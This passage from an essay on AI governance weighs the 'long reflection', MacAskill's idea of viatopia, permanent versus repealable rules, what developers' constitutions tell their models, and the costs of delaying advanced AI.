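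Making everyone wait that long would be hard. If there is a 1 percent chance each century that some group will stop waiting and settle the stars on its own terms, the reflection has a 90 percent chance of lasting 1,000 years but only a 37 percent chance of lasting 10,000. A powerful world authority could lower the risk, but, as Hanson warns, it might itself lock in people's values.

Some of Ord's readers ask why the reflection should take so long if people already have trustworthy AGI, which might work through a thousand years of argument in a few months. People would then have to accept its conclusions on trust or spend a long time checking them. If everyone trusted the same AGI, their agreement would be weak evidence that they were right.

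AI may still be able to help people deliberate. Researchers at Google DeepMind trained a language model to mediate group discussions of divisive political issues, and found that the groups reached wider agreement. Such agreement is useful for writing a law, but less clearly so for finding out whether a whole society is mistaken, which may depend on a few people who refuse to agree.

MacAskill now prefers the more general idea of viatopia, which Forethought's *Viatopia* (2026) defines as "an intermediate state of society that is on track for a near-best future". The long reflection is one version of this idea. Such a society would have things that are useful whatever people later choose, such as wealth, scientific knowledge and ways of avoiding war. Its people would be able and willing to reflect on their values, and many futures would remain possible.

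MacAskill contrasts this with designing an ideal society, which earlier generations attempted with confidence but did badly. He also rejects just solving whichever problem is most urgent, because advanced AI will bring many huge problems at once and people will need some way to choose between them.

In the workshop example, a viatopia would be like 110. It scores 5, lower than the 6 at 000, but the next improvement leads to 111. To reach a viatopia, a society might therefore have to give up a more comfortable arrangement, and its leaders would have to persuade people that a good position for further improvement was worth the loss.

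They would also have to recognise a good position. MacAskill points out that lost travellers can sensibly head for high ground without knowing their final destination. But nobody can see where a set of institutions leads in the way that travellers can see the country from a hilltop. The workshop's manager needed a list of all eight scores to tell that 110 was promising. Some of the features MacAskill lists, such as wealth and technology, would be just as useful to a tyrant.

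*Bootstrapping to viatopia* proposes smaller first steps. The leading country could pause AI development briefly without losing its lead, then use better AI advice to decide whether to extend the pause. It could also invite every country to a convention that would have one month to write a constitution for a world with AGI. That is a short time, since the framers of the US Constitution took almost four months to write one for a single country. A rushed world constitution would be less dangerous if it had to be renewed.

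### What developers tell their models

AI systems may advise on many of these decisions, so their developers' instructions could matter. In its January 2026 constitution for its Claude models, Anthropic wrote that granting AI systems irrevocable, high-stakes power would call for extreme caution, and that it wanted to avoid doing so for now where possible. It asked Claude to be wary of making the world less diverse and, where feasible, to act in ways that people with very different outlooks could accept. Anthropic expected to find mistakes in the constitution and to revise it.

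A late 2025 version of OpenAI's Model Spec included the principle that humanity should control how AI is used and how its behaviour is shaped.

Written principles are weak evidence of how a model will behave. The freedom to revise these principles lets a company correct a mistake, but if billions of people rely on the model, it also lets a few employees change the advice that all of those people receive.

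### Can openness be permanent?

If a later majority can repeal a rule meant to keep the future open, the rule can't stop a majority that wants to close it. But a rule that nobody can repeal is itself a lock-in. MacAskill's list for viatopia has this tension because it includes both keeping many futures possible and having structures that people cannot easily overturn.

Ord suggests in *The Precipice* that we should lock in only the minimising of lock-in. For the workshop, this might mean a contract that forbids it to sign any other permanent contract. All eight arrangements would stay within reach, so the workshop would lose nothing by the reachability measure. But it would lose the power to bind itself, which is sometimes valuable. A society without that power could not permanently abolish torture or guarantee peace to a rival.

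The word "minimising" allows for some permanent rules. A ban on slavery takes one option from would-be slave owners and preserves almost all the options of the people they would enslave. A rule that nobody may ban criticism helps a society discover its other mistakes. On this view, making basic rights permanent would preserve more options than it removed.

The usual objection to making today's values permanent is that earlier generations would have made slavery permanent with equal confidence. In 1861 the US Congress tried to do so by approving a constitutional amendment that would have barred any later amendment letting Congress abolish slavery in the states. The Civil War began before enough states had ratified it. Forethought's *The trajectory of the future could soon get set in stone* imagines an AGI enforcing future constitutions. If one had enforced the 1861 amendment, slavery might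 have survived even if its defenders had lost a war.

Some of our own moral beliefs are probably wrong too. *Don't leave your fingerprints on the future* argues that most people would do worse by their own standards if they locked in their current morals. This is a strong argument against locking in a whole moral code, but a weaker one against locking in the means of correcting it. The 1861 amendment would have protected slavery, whose victims had no vote and no right to object. A permanent rule letting everyone challenge the arrangements they live under would have counted against slavery. People would still disagree about who "everyone" includes, and we may also be wrongly excluding animals or digital minds.

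A rule can also be very hard to change without being impossible to change. Suppose a repeal needs two large majorities 20 years apart. If a passing mood gave a bad repeal a 10 percent chance of winning each vote, and the votes were independent, it would have only a 1 percent chance of winning both. A lasting change of opinion could still succeed. Burnham's principle that humans must "always" keep control and Casar's permanent ban would be easier to defend if they could be repealed this way, because people might one day have good reasons to trust some AI systems with more authority.

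### What waiting costs

Keeping the future open also keeps bad options open. Suppose a society could fix a future worth 70 out of 100, or leave the choice to later generations, who will end up with either 100 or 20. Leaving the choice open is better only if the chance of the good result is above 62.5 percent. More reflection might raise that chance, but a long wait also gives would-be dictators more opportunities to seize power.

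Delaying AI also means that some people die who could have been saved. In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei (2026) argues for slower progress, but mentions that his father died of a disease that became curable a few years later. About 60 million people die each year. If advanced AI could eventually prevent a tenth of those deaths, each year of delay would mean 6 million more deaths. Someone who counted only people alive today should still accept a year's delay if it reduced the chance of a catastrophe that killed all 8 billion of them by more than 0.075 percentage points. If AI could prevent half of all deaths, the reduction would have to be more than 0.375 points.

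Enforcing a delay also carries risks. Some supporters of an international agreement to halt work on superintelligence accept that inspections could leak sensitive information and that the agreement could give authoritarian governments new opportunities.

Giving up advanced AI for good could itself leave humanity stuck. Some longtermists argue that without it, people may never settle the stars or protect themselves from every natural disaster. But nobody has shown that people could not do the same work more slowly without AI, and the argument counts much more against a permanent ban than against a delay. Ord's estimate of natural risks implies about a 0.1 percent chance of extinction or unrecoverable collapse over another 1,000 years. Human-made risks are probably much larger, and AI might reduce some of them while adding others.

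A temporary ban might also become permanent. The officials who enforced it would have jobs to protect, and the researchers who knew how to build the technology would retire. Japan rearmed after an American fleet arrived, but a worldwide ban on AI would leave no outsiders to pressure governments to end it. If the ban expired every ten years unless governments renewed it, its supporters would at least have to defend it each time.
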